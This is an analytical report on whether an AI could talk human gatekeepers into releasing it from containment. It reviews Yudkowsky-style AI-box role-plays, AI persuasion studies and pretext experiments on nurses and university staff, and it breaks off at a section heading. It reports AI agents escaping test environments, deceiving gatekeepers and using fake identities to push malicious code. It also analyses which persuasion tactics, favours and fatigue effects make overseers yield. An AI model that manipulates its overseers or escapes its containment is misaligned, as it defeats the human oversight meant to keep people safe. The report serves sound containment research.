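# Could an AI talk its way out of containment? The controlled evidence on human gatekeepers

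## What the claim says and what would count as evidence for it

AI containment means keeping an AI system in an environment that restricts its access to networks, tools and people. Developers and testers contain systems whose behaviour they do not yet trust. Someone has to run the environment, so there is always a person who can loosen the restrictions. A gatekeeper is a person who can widen an AI's access and must refuse when the AI should not have more. A release is any act by a gatekeeper that gives the AI access it was not supposed to have.

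The claim is that a capable AI could talk a gatekeeper into releasing it. *AI Boxing*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum devoted largely to AI risk, splits containment into two separate problems: stopping the system from interacting with the world, and stopping it from convincing someone to let it out. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had hacked their way out of a walled-off test environment (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, 2026), so even a gatekeeper who never gave in would not make containment safe. This report is about the second problem, in which a gatekeeper who gives in makes good engineering useless.

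### An engineer and a request

Suppose an engineer runs an offline environment where her colleagues test a new model on programming tasks. Partway through a task, the model sends her a request to approve network access, with the explanation that it cannot finish without a missing software package.

The AI's request may be honest. The gatekeeper has to find out whether the task needs the connection, whether she could fetch the package herself, and whether the rules of the test allow either. If the rules forbid the connection and she opens it anyway, that is a release, even if nothing bad follows. She can release the AI just by approving a change to a settings file when she is busy, without believing that it deserves its freedom.

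People now face decisions like hers in practice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used to give agents in its cybersecurity tests open internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026, agents used that access to act against real people and organisations. AISI had chosen to grant the access without anyone talking it into doing so. It will now require staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, so somebody will have a job like the engineer's.

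### Persuasion, manipulation, social engineering, pretext

From here on, this report uses "persuasion" broadly, to mean changing what someone believes or does through communication. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, add that the target can in principle resist it, which separates it from coercion. They divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which works openly through evidence and sound argument, and manipulation, which works covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how a person decides. Deception is manipulation that induces false beliefs. Their definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, so if the package was never missing, the model deceived the engineer whether or not it "meant" to.

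Some other authors reserve "persuasion" for the rational kind, while *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) restricts it to communication that misleads or manipulates. The broad sense suits the gatekeeper case better because a release counts even if it follows from an accurate but one-sided argument. Jones and Bergen also doubt that there is a clear line between choosing facts selectively and manipulating.

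In security, social engineering means getting people to break a security rule by deceiving or pressuring them. The *social engineering* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, covers deceiving a person into revealing sensitive information, granting unauthorised access or enabling fraud. A pretext is the false identity or story that makes the request look legitimate. *What is pretexting?*, by Holdsworth and Kosinski, describes it as how an attacker wins the victim's trust. A message to the engineer that falsely claimed to come from her manager would be social engineering with a pretext. Phishing is the mass-produced form of social engineering, which uses deceptive messages to get a click, a password or a payment.

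### Two starting views

The disagreement dates back to at least 2002, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published a set of rules for role-plays in which one person plays a confined AI and another its gatekeeper. The page opens with a dialogue between two unnamed people. One cannot imagine any argument that would work and says, "No matter what it says, I can always just say no." The other answers that "Humans are not secure" and that a mind far beyond the human level would make the gatekeeper want to let it out.

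The first speaker has a reasonable case. A gatekeeper can refuse without winning the argument or even following it, and an organisation can choose people who are good at refusing and give them a rule that leaves no room for judgment. For example, if the engineer may never open a connection during a test, it doesn't matter how good the model's reasons are.

The second speaker can reply that the ability to refuse doesn't help a person who no longer wants to. Criminals with ordinary human abilities already persuade employees to break rules they know. Containment also requires every gatekeeper to refuse every time, because the AI needs only one lapse.

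I think much of the disagreement comes from treating two different statements as rivals. One is that a person can refuse, and the other is about how often people do refuse under a given kind of pressure. Experiments can measure that frequency, but not for a persuader that does not exist yet. Low release rates against today's models would therefore not refute the second speaker's claim about a vastly superior mind. High release rates against today's models, or against ordinary human con artists, would seriously weaken the first speaker's position, because they would show that a superior mind isn't needed.

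### Five steps, each of which can fail

Levy and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI divide the threat into four steps: a person and an AI discuss a question, the AI tries to persuade the person, the person is persuaded, and the decision takes effect. In the gatekeeper case, it helps to assume that the AI attempts persuasion and to divide the sequence into slightly smaller steps.

1. The AI can reach a person. If its requests go into a log that nobody reads, the matter ends there.
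2. The person engages. The engineer may look only at the name of the package and skip the explanation.
3. A belief changes. She comes to think that the connection is necessary, or harmless, or allowed.
4. She acts. People often accept an argument and still follow the rule.
5. No second person or technical barrier stops the act. A colleague may have to countersign, or a firewall may block the connection whatever she approves.

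The chance of a release along this route is the product of the chances of the five steps, each given that the earlier steps have happened. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of release is only 33%. But a tired gatekeeper can skip some of the steps by approving a request out of habit, without changing any belief.

In the most serious episode in the AISI tests, an agent got through the early steps but failed at the later ones. It created fake online identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused after a student in Texas spotted the malware and warned them, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). AISI noted that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier behind it.

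Separating the steps also explains some of the disagreement among experts. Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers how much a scheming AI would raise the chance of a bad decision in five imagined cases, compared with an AI that was not scheming. Their average estimates were roughly 20 to 30 percentage points (pp). But for the case of an engineer who merges vulnerable code, individual estimates ranged from under 5 pp to over 30 pp. The low estimate came from someone who expected automatic monitors to catch the flaw anyway (step five), and a high one came from someone who expected engineers to trust a reliable assistant (step three). Eight people are too few to settle the disagreement, and the FAR.AI team has yet to run its experiments on humans.

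### Why a shift in opinion is not a release rate

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure step three. In one experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), for example, professional canvassers moved people's attitudes by an average of 6.9 percentage points, and AI moved them by 5.9 points more. The 5.9 points are a difference in average attitude change, so they don't mean that about 6% more gatekeepers would give way.

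How far an AI raises the average safety rating does not determine how many people would approve its release, because that depends on how many ratings cross the approval threshold. Suppose 100 engineers rate the safety of a connection from 0 to 100, each approves it at 70 or above, and an AI raises the average rating by 6 points. If all of them started at 20 and each rose by 6, none approve. If all started at 20 and ten jumped to 80 while the rest did not move, 10% approve. If all started at 65 and each rose by 6, all approve.

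Changing people's beliefs can also have little to do with changing their actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk with UK adults about real petitions, while a control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. In the second experiment, the persuasive conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, though with so few conditions a moderate correlation could have been missed. Supplying information about the issue was the best strategy for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, which is stronger evidence that the two effects differ. The effect on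 signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause, unlike a gatekeeper who starts out opposed to the request.

### Many attempts, two approvers

Let p be the chance that a single attempt ends in a release. If attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one carries no information about the next, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

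1 − (1 − p)^n

If a gatekeeper has a 2% chance of releasing the AI on each attempt, the chance of at least one release in 50 independent attempts is about 64%. At 0.1% per attempt, it is about 5%. Small experiments cannot detect the difference between these two rates. Even if the true rate were 3%, a study of 100 people would record no releases about one time in twenty.

Independence is a strong assumption, because some people yield more easily than others and repeated attempts on one person all depend on that person's susceptibility. If 2% of gatekeepers always yield and the rest never do, the average success rate is still 2% per attempt, but fifty attempts on one randomly chosen gatekeeper have only a 2% chance of at least one success. If half never yield and half yield 4% of the time, the chance is about 44%. An AI that can approach fifty different gatekeepers once each again has a 64%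 chance, provided they do not warn one another.

The value of p can also change between attempts. A refusal may lower it by putting the gatekeeper on guard, or raise it by teaching the AI what to try next. Repetition matters too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused a coding agent's commands, one of which the experimenters had replaced with a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after fifty or more earlier prompts. If gatekeepers tire in this way, a formula that uses the early value of p understates the risk.

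A second approver adds less protection the more closely the two approvers' decisions are correlated. If each yields 20% of the time, independently, both yield 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, both yield 12% of the time, and with perfect correlation 20%, the same as with one approver. Decisions become correlated when approvers read the same summary, face the same deadline or trust each other's judgment. In one scenario that Levy and colleagues wrote, a chief executive, a technology chief and the chair of the board have all taken advice from the same AI for months, so their agreement is worth little as a check. The correlation can also be negative. If pressure on one approver makes the other more suspicious, both yield less than 4% of the time.

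### Control groups, preregistration and external validity

Across all sessions in the Anthropic study, testers caught the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time and approved it about 86% of the time, with no reported attempt to persuade them. If an experimenter had sent the same command with a clever argument attached and counted 86% approvals, they would need a control group, meaning participants who get no persuasion or a neutral version of it. Without one, they would attribute to the argument approvals that came from habit. Studies therefore need to report both the compliance rate (the share of people who did what the AI asked), which measures the danger, and its difference from the control group's rate, which measures how much persuasion added to that danger.

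Another safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and planned analyses in a time-stamped public repository before they collect data. VU Amsterdam's *Preregistration* guide explains that this separates tests planned in advance from patterns noticed afterwards. The Center for Open Science, which promotes the practice, adds that it helps "open the file drawer" of unpublished results. Unpublished failures are especially important here because if fifty teams each make one attempt on a gatekeeper who yields 2% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will have a startling success to publish.

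External validity is how far a result holds for people, places and stakes other than those tested. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, and they worked in a practice environment where they had no project of their own to lose. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants to talk to the AI, which completes the first two steps in advance, and they note that signing a petition requires little of the signer. A gatekeeper has a duty to refuse, a job at stake and perhaps some training, all of which should lower the release rate. Months of daily work with a helpful model might raise it, but a ten-minute conversation between strangers can't measure that effect.

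### The kinds of evidence

No existing body of evidence covers all five steps with real gatekeepers, so the case has to be pieced together from different kinds of study. The AI-box role-plays can show that a particular person gave in during a game, and Yudkowsky called their results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Experiments in which staff receive a request under a pretext can show how often people with real duties break a real rule, but the persuader is human. Phishing trials have large samples and compare messages written with and without AI, but they measure an act as small as a click.

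Experiments in which an AI asks a person to do something most closely resemble the moment of release, though the stakes are usually low. Contests between AI and skilled human persuaders can show whether AI adds to the danger organisations already face from people. Other studies can show whether a persuader does better by hiding its aims or by building trust over time. Simulations in which a model plays the human can be repeated thousands of times and can suggest what to test on people, but they don't measure how often people would release an AI. Case records of insiders, guards and help desks prove that real gatekeepers have given way when the stakes were high, but they rarely include refusals.

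## The AI-box role-plays and what they can prove

In Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, one person plays an AI in a text chat with a gatekeeper and wins if the gatekeeper lets the AI out. Yudkowsky wrote the rules after playing twice. In those two games, the players had agreed only on secrecy and a minimum length of two hours.

### The protocol

The players agree on a minimum time, and the gatekeeper has to keep talking until it is up. Yudkowsky recommended at least two hours. If the AI is still confined by then, the gatekeeper wins and the AI player pays the gatekeeper an agreed sum. The AI player may lie, and may promise or threaten anything within the story, but may not bribe or threaten the gatekeeper in real life. The gatekeeper can resist with good arguments, bad arguments or none, and can drop out of character at any point.

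The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases the AI. The gatekeeper does not lose by typing the words of release by mistake, or by accepting a blueprint or a limited internet connection that a real AI could use to escape. The gatekeeper has sole authority over the decision and cannot consult friends or refer it to a committee. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. If the gatekeeper tests something the AI has made, the AI player decides the result. Afterwards both players keep everything but the outcome secret, unless they agree to publish.

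These rules guarantee the first two of the five steps to a release (the AI reaches a person, who engages) and remove the fifth (a colleague or a technical barrier stops the act). The role-plays therefore test whether conversation alone can change one person's mind and get them to act on it.

### Three releases in five games

Yudkowsky's protocol page lists two games. He played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July, and both released him. His essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three later games that he never added to the page. He played these after people started offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing him. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

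Three releases in five games is 60%, but five games give only a very rough estimate of the underlying rate. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 14.7% to 94.7%. If the true rate were at the lower bound, Yudkowsky would have had a 2.5% chance of winning three or more of the five games, and if it were at the upper bound, he would have had a 2.5% chance of winning three or fewer. A reader who sees only the protocol page will count two releases in two games, which gives an interval of 15.8% to 100%.

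Even that wide interval depends on treating the gatekeepers as a random sample of the people we care about, but they volunteered and Yudkowsky chose among them. His stated policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them. He broke this policy for the three later games, whose gatekeepers seemed to him merely curious.

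Yudkowsky won both of the games with smaller stakes and only one of the three with larger stakes. This is weak evidence that money makes gatekeepers harder to persuade, because if the stakes made no difference and the three releases fell at random among the five games, both of the smaller-stakes games would end in release 30% of the time.

### Other players

*I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a LessWrong post from September 2013, describes two wins by Tuxedage, who probably has the longest record of any player after Yudkowsky. Tuxedage won one game as gatekeeper, when the AI player conceded after 80 minutes. In the other, Tuxedage played the AI against SoundLogic, a stranger who had won all his previous games as gatekeeper and who lost $40 by giving in.

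Tuxedage had already lost once as the AI, in January 2013, and lost twice more before the end of September. The gatekeepers in those two later games had offered the most money. Each paid $300 to play and would have paid another $750 if they had let the AI out. Alexei, the first gatekeeper, put Tuxedage's chance of winning at 2%, and the anonymous second put it below 1%. Tuxedage's own estimates were 90% and 85%. If those estimates had been right, the chance of losing both games would have been 1.5%.

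Both gatekeepers said they had come close to giving in, and estimated that Tuxedage would beat an average person 80% or 90% of the time. Tuxedage was less sure, and wondered whether the earlier win had been luck and whether the gatekeepers were justifying what they had paid. After one more win, Tuxedage's record was three wins and three losses. One of those six games was played as gatekeeper. In the other five, Tuxedage played the AI and was released twice, which gives an interval of 5.3% to 85.3% for the release rate.

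*How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) gives the most detailed account of a release. pinkgothic, who played the AI, published the surviving logs with the gatekeeper's consent. The two regularly wrote role-play fiction together. pinkgothic expected to lose, and the gatekeeper had put the AI's chance of winning at 0%. They had agreed that the AI would lose at two and a half hours, but the gatekeeper forgot to check the clock and released it two minutes later. The release counts under Yudkowsky's rules, which let a game continue for as long as the gatekeeper keeps talking, but the gatekeeper had already held out for the full agreed time.

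A third party who reviewed that game accepted the result, with the one reservation that the players' agreed backstory may have encouraged the gatekeeper to trust the AI. In that backstory, he headed the project and employed competent engineers. pinkgothic also thought the win owed more to luck than to skill.

In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a player called datawitch describes giving in to a housemate, Ra, after about four hours of typing from separate rooms. No money was at stake, and they hadn't announced the game beforehand. datawitch had at first thought losing was impossible, and afterwards could still only partly believe it had happened.

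AI players who lose sometimes write about it too. One spent two frustrating hours against a gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucracy, declaring tests illegal and going off to check with colleagues. The AI player lost under Yudkowsky's rules, but first obtained the medical databases of 500 hospitals, live video from people's phones and permission to release nanobots into the atmosphere. Any sensible containment plan would count those concessions as releases, so the game can also make gatekeepers look safer than they are.

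### The missing games

Nobody knows how many games people have played. Tuxedage believed in 2013 that AI wins were rare exceptions among very many games, while Justin Corwin, another early player, reported winning many, but not all, of his games as the AI. A commenter on datawitch's post had won as gatekeeper without reporting it, and suggested that others had probably done the same because a predictable win doesn't seem worth writing up.

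Suppose players report every release but only a fraction r of the games in which the gatekeeper holds out. If the true release rate is p, the share of releases among the reported games is

p / (p + (1 − p)r)

If 10% of games ended in release, and players reported every release but only one in nine gatekeeper wins, half of all reported games would end in release. Yudkowsky disclosed his losses, so selective reporting affects his own record less than it affects a tally of everyone's games. He also suggested that players announce each game in advance, which would have shown how many games were played if everyone had done it.

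### What the games leave uncontrolled

A complete tally would still not show how much the persuasion contributed, because the games had no control group. A control group would be gatekeepers who chat for just as long with someone who makes no case for release. Few of them would probably open the box, but some might, out of tiredness or politeness, or because a release makes a better story. datawitch called the four-hour game exhausting, and without a comparison it's impossible to say how much of that release was due to Ra's arguments and how much to the game's length.

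Secrecy makes it hard to know even what happened in the role-plays. Yudkowsky explained in July 2002 that people who read a transcript would say it wouldn't have convinced them. When pinkgothic published a log, one reader did say he would never have done what the gatekeeper did, but he also found the log very convincing evidence for the more important claim, that somebody would let a real AI out. datawitch gives a better reason for secrecy, which is that both players would have behaved differently if they had expected an audience.

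The drawback is that outsiders can't rule out a staged result. Several critics suspected that gatekeepers had agreed to announce a release because it would draw attention to the risks of AI. Yudkowsky wrote that he hadn't bribed anyone or violated the spirit of the experiment, and that he "just did it the hard way". Tuxedage let a previous opponent read the logs of the SoundLogic game and confirm that the players had kept to the rules. This is some evidence against staging, though that opponent came from the same chat room.

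The players' shared subculture, and some players' knowledge of their gatekeepers, probably also raise the release rate above what one would find among, say, bank clerks. Yudkowsky's protocol assumes by default that the gatekeeper knows the AI project intimately and is familiar with theories about superhuman AI. People who discuss such theories for pleasure may be unusually willing to follow a strange argument to its conclusion. Tuxedage studied SoundLogic's opinions before playing, and pinkgothic and Ra each knew their gatekeeper well. It is less clear whether the release rate is higher than it would be among AI developers, since some of them belong to the same subculture.

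The stakes are also low. A gatekeeper who gives in loses a few dollars and some pride, and endangers nobody. Some games were played for larger sums, but the winnings from Tuxedage's three games that September went or would have gone to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported Yudkowsky's work on AI risk, so a gatekeeper who approved of the institute could think of losing as a donation. Several commenters on datawitch's post offered to play for more, and two of them would have bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that they would not let the AI out. An AI player who can afford to lose should take such a bet if their chance of success is better than about one in eleven.

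Having a human play the AI biases the result in both directions. A person types slowly, tires and knows far less than a current model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that AI shifts attitudes more than professional canvassers do, which suggests that a human stand-in may now understate the danger. But the AI player also decides how the AI was built and what every test of it shows, which no confined AI could do. This stops the gatekeeper from checking the AI's claims, which would be a real gatekeeper's best defence. Alexei, playing the gatekeeper, worried about this beforehand and got the rule reversed, so that he decided the facts of the story. He won, but a single game can't show that the change was the reason.

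The hardest problem to fix is that a gatekeeper can win by refusing everything. Tuxedage disliked how easy this was and wrote stricter rules, under which the gatekeeper has to read and answer each message and can't do anything else at the same time, but refusing everything still wins. A real gatekeeper who did that would be useless, because she would also block tests that need a connection. Her job would be to tell good requests from bad ones, and the game includes no good ones. Holding out is therefore evidence that gatekeepers can be stubborn, but little evidence about their judgment. It also makes releases more surprising that these gatekeepers knew refusing was always the right move. A better experiment would include requests that the gatekeeper ought to approve.

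### One counterexample is enough, but for what?

Yudkowsky can accept nearly all of this and still say that it misses the point. When a member of a mailing list asked what the games were supposed to prove, he answered that he wanted to prove wrong the people who couldn't imagine being persuaded. If someone claims that no argument could persuade them, one that does is enough to refute them, however many others have failed. A small sample of hand-picked gatekeepers is not a problem for this purpose, because the people who make the claim are the ones to test.

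This also explains why Yudkowsky didn't mind that the game was lopsided. He distinguished it from ordinary role-playing, in which both sides should have a fair chance. If the AI player had turned out to have no chance in the experiment, that would have been a valid answer to the question. By this standard, pinkgothic's game was closer to role-playing, because it began as a new way to enjoy an old hobby.

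I think the defence works against the common inference from "I can't think of an argument that would move me" to "there is no such argument". McFadzean knew that Russell had given in, replied that this proved nothing about himself, and then gave in too. SoundLogic at first put his chance of losing at 1%, pinkgothic's gatekeeper put his at zero, and both lost. But Alexei and the anonymous gatekeeper were about as confident and held out, so a gatekeeper's confidence doesn't tell us much about whether he will give in.

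The defence is harder to sustain when the claim is about a real box. If the reports are true, the games show that a person determined to win a game can be talked into losing it. Someone can accept that and still maintain that nobody could talk them into releasing a system they believed might kill people. The games refute this only if we assume that the person's resolve at work would be no firmer than a player's. One commenter made this objection to datawitch's account, pointing out that datawitch obviously knew no dangerous AI was involved.

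datawitch replied that the game is also much harder for the AI. It has a couple of hours instead of months, a merely human mind, and no way out except the gatekeeper's explicit consent. That is a good reply, but it doesn't show that the two differences cancel out, and datawitch didn't claim that they do. datawitch called the wins "at least weak evidence" that a superintelligent AI could talk its way out, which seems about right.

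Anyone who excuses the sampling on the grounds that one success is enough can't then use the same games to estimate how often gatekeepers give in. One success is reason enough for an organisation not to rely on its staff's assurances that they would never yield. But the organisation still wouldn't know whether one trained employee in three would yield or one in three thousand, and a second approver might be ample protection at the lower rate and hopeless at the higher one.

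### How the games entered the academic literature

Papers on containment still cited the games. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) listed the protocol page as a reference in *Thinking Inside the Box*, a paper on how to control an AI that only answers questions. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) relied on the games more heavily in *The AGI Containment Problem*. They wrote that Yudkowsky had persuaded gatekeepers to let him out despite a monetary incentive to refuse, and that others had replicated the result. They didn't mention that he had lost two of his five games.

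Babcock and colleagues took this to suggest that, past some level of intelligence, developers shouldn't let an untrusted AI hold two-way conversations. That may be a sensible precaution, but the games can't show that such a level exists or where it is, because nobody varied the intelligence of the AI player. "Replicated" also overstates the evidence, which is a handful of games that volunteers played under different rules and chose whether to report.

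*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) is more careful, describing the games as "informal studies" that give reason to think the human side of containment is difficult. But it also treats them as data on the strategies an AI would use to persuade people. Yudkowsky's transcripts are secret, and the logs that other players have published show only what human hobbyists tried on one another.

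The *Guidelines* are more useful on what the games leave out. Very few people need direct contact with a contained AI, so its developers can screen and train them, which nobody did with the volunteers. But someone could also release the AI through an action that seems harmless to them, such as plugging in a cable, especially if they don't understand what it would do. Yudkowsky excluded that kind of release from his game, and according to the *Guidelines*, nobody had explored how an AI might cause one as of 2017.

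## Experiments in which staff were asked, under a pretext, to break a rule

Since the 1960s, researchers have run experiments in which a stranger with a false story contacts people at work and asks for something they ought to refuse. The staff don't know it is an experiment, so unlike players in an AI-box game, they have good reason to think the consequences are real. None of these studies involved an AI, but they show how often people with ordinary duties comply.

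### Nurses and an unknown doctor

In a study that the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published in 1966, a researcher telephoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. He introduced himself as Dr Smith, whom none of them had met, and told each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug whose label set a maximum of 10 mg a day. He said he was in a hurry and would sign the form when he arrived, in about ten minutes. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a critical guide to the study, 21 of the 22 nurses went to give the drug. A hidden observer stopped them first, and the pills were inert.

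The nurses had three reasons to refuse: the hospital didn't allow orders by telephone, the drug wasn't on the ward's stock list, and the box showed that the dose was too high. Only one nurse questioned who the caller was. When the researchers interviewed the 21 who had obeyed, about half hadn't noticed the overdose and the rest had assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe, so Dr Smith never had to argue that it was. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by phone and became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused, so staff on these wards were used to breaking the telephone rule.

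In 1977, Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 hospital nurses with another order for an overdose, and only 2 of them prepared to give it. Unlike in the earlier experiment, the caller used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, which they also knew, and the nurses could consult colleagues. Textbooks often treat the study as a failed replication despite these differences.

Both samples are tiny, but the gap is too wide to be easily explained by chance. The 95% confidence intervals run from 77% to almost 100% for Hofling's nurses and from 1% to 35% for Rank and Jacobson's. It is harder to say which of the three changes mattered, because they were all made at once. A known doctor's name should, if anything, make an order easier to trust, so the other two changes probably explain most of the difference. Nurses who knew what too much Valium does could judge the order themselves,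 and being able to ask a colleague meant they didn't have to defy a doctor alone. Nurses may also have become more willing to challenge doctors in the eleven years between the studies.

Having colleagues in the room does not always stop people from following a wrong order, which is another instance of the problem of correlated approvers. Simply Psychology also describes a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues, in which someone playing a senior doctor gave 48 paediatric resuscitation teams an incorrect drug order, and 24 followed it. Teams were more likely to follow the order when their members were poor at challenging one another and when the "doctor" behaved more hierarchically.

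### Keys for a stranger

Jan-Willem Bullée, a doctoral researcher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, ran the most useful modern experiments of this type on the university's own staff. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2015) sent 31 people to the offices of 118 employees to ask for their office keys. The researchers had already warned a randomly chosen group of the employees about social engineering. Of the employees who had not been warned, 62.5% handed over their keys, compared with 37.0% of those who had.

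The warning therefore reduced compliance by 25.5 percentage points, though with a sample of this size the true reduction could plausibly be about 8 to 43 points. Bullée's 2017 thesis, *Experimental social engineering*, reports nearly the same rates for an enlarged sample of 162 employees, 58.6% without a warning and 37.0% with one. Bullée recalled in the University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017) that people often gave the visitors a whole set of keys, including those to their home and car, which was far more than the visitors had asked for.

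The university used electronic keys that staff activate at special terminals. *Physical Location of Smart Key Activators*, a related study, found that employees near a terminal were about as likely to hand over their keys as those further away. Adding terminals would therefore not have made the building safer.

A compliance rate of 37% is a big improvement for an individual, but it gives little protection to a building where any of several people can let a stranger in. If a visitor asks five warned employees for their keys, and they decide independently and nobody raises the alarm, the visitor has a 90% chance of getting at least one key. Without a warning, the chance is over 99%. An organisation would have the same problem if any one of five gatekeepers could let an AI out.

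### A warning that wore off

In the telephone experiment, four students phoned 48 researchers in one building at Twente. The callers claimed that the researcher's computer was sending out spam and asked them to download and run a program from an untrusted website. Some of the 48 had received a leaflet about scams, together with a card holder that carried a reminder to verify requests. Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (2016), report these results:

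| Group | Complied | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 12 of 26 | 46% |
| Warning one week before | 1 of 11 | 9% |
| Warning two weeks before | 6 of 11 | 55% |

The numbers are too small to confirm the apparent pattern, in which the warning worked very well for a week and was useless after two. Such a pattern would be bad news for any organisation that relies on annual training. Bullée and colleagues used a chi-squared test and found that the one-week group differed significantly from both of the others, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.02. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ.) Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, gives about 0.06 in both cases, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

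The design adds to the uncertainty. The researchers assigned the warning by department, and the 48 people came from only nine research groups, so one unusually cautious department could account for much of the one-week result. They also counted anyone who didn't remember the warning as unwarned. People who remember a leaflet about scams are probably more careful to begin with, so this would exaggerate the benefit of the warning. It also means that everyone in the two-week group remembered the warning, and more than half of them still ran the program, so if the effect did fade, it wasn't because they had forgotten the leaflet.

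The larger sample in Bullée's thesis makes the benefit itself more credible. Among 92 people, 40% of those who had not been warned complied, compared with 17.2% of those who had. Bullée again concludes that such campaigns help only in the short term. *Effectiveness of social engineering interventions over time*, a student meta-analysis of studies from 2015 to 2021, also supports the view that interventions work. It reports an average effect of half a standard deviation, which is conventionally considered medium-sized.

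How fast the protection fades may depend on how often people can practise what they learned. Employees who learn to lock their screens can do it several times a day until it becomes a habit. Fraudulent calls are rare, so employees get little or no practice in refusing them. Gatekeepers would probably be somewhere in between, depending on how often they received requests they ought to refuse.

### Favours, authority and who gives way

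Bullée's unwarned employees also heard a pretext, so the comparison shows how much a warning reduces compliance, not how much the pretext increases it. Measuring the effect of persuasion requires varying the persuasion. In the experiment where visitors asked employees for their keys, half the visitors invoked authority, and this made no significant difference. A study of 118 people could easily have missed a moderate effect, but the result does suggest that a good part of the danger comes from the request itself, since people are used to helping someone who turns up at the door.

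Gifts seem to make people more likely to reveal a password. Happ, Melzer and Steffgen (2016), in *Trick with treat*, had student interviewers ask 1,208 people for their passwords during a short survey about computer security. Everyone got chocolate, some at the start, some just before the password question, and the control group only at the end, after they had answered. In the control group, 29.8% revealed a password, compared with 39.9% of those who got the chocolate at the start and 47.9% of those who got it just before the question (Melzer 2017, *Social Engineering by Chocolate*, a conference talk).

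The interviewers relied on people's word that the passwords were real. They asked each person whether they had told the truth, and these percentages cover only the 724 who said yes. Excluding people because of an answer they gave after the gift can distort the comparison between groups. If we divide the same number of passwords by everyone originally in each group, the shares fall to about 18%, 25% and 27%. The gift still makes a difference, but its timing hardly matters any more.

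Even if every password was genuine, the respondents were members of the public, some as young as 12. They gave away something of their own, whereas a gatekeeper gives away something that belongs to her employer and may later have to explain why. However, a model that has spent weeks fixing an engineer's bugs has done her a much larger favour than giving her a piece of chocolate. The experiment did not test whether larger favours get larger concessions.

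Michael Workman looked instead for the characteristics of people who yield. Workman (2008), in *A test of interventions for security threats from social engineering*, gave people a questionnaire and observed how they behaved when faced with social engineering. How seriously they took the threat, how trusting they were, how strongly they felt commitments and how readily they obeyed authority all strongly indicated whether an attack would succeed. In a companion paper, *Wisecrackers*, Workman drew on marketing research for the idea that whatever makes an advertising campaign work on someone may also make a pretext work on them.

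Workman found that people who were more obedient to authority yielded more often, while Bullée found that using authority made no significant difference to a visitor's success. These findings are compatible, because someone who readily obeys might hand over a key even to a visitor who claims no authority. Workman's result is also a correlation, so the cause may be some other trait that goes along with obedience.

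Workman then compared countermeasures in a randomised test and found that the best one depended on which of these factors was most prominent, so there is reason to doubt that a single training course would suit every gatekeeper. An engineer who trusts the model too much needs different help from one who can't say no to her manager. The finding also supports choosing gatekeepers carefully, as the 2017 containment guidelines recommend. However, a questionnaire that predicts behaviour on average can still be badly wrong about one person.

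### Hardly anyone expects to comply

In the AI-box games, the gatekeepers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they would give in, and these experiments show the same problem in larger groups. *Psychological manipulation*, Bullée's summary of his work, written for the security research centre CREST, describes a survey in which Dutch academic researchers were asked how they would respond to such requests. None of them expected to install software for an unknown caller, and 3% expected to hand a stranger their office key. In the experiments, 40% of employees installed the software and 59% handed over their key.

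Hofling's team had found an even wider gap. When they described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, 31 said they would refuse. In both cases, though, the people who made the predictions were not the people who received the request, which may explain part of the gap. Most of Hofling's 33 were students, and none of them had an impatient doctor on the phone.

Hearing about results like these may not help gatekeepers much. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, 65% of participants obeyed instructions to give another person what they thought were electric shocks of up to 450 volts. Mazzocco and colleagues asked 414 adults to predict behaviour in that experiment, in a 2025 study reported by Simply Psychology. The adults expected less obedience from themselves than from others. Half of them learned the 65% figure before they answered, but it made no significant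 difference to their predictions about themselves. If gatekeepers are similar, telling them that 59% of university staff gave away their keys won't convince them that they might do it too.

### What is different about a gatekeeper

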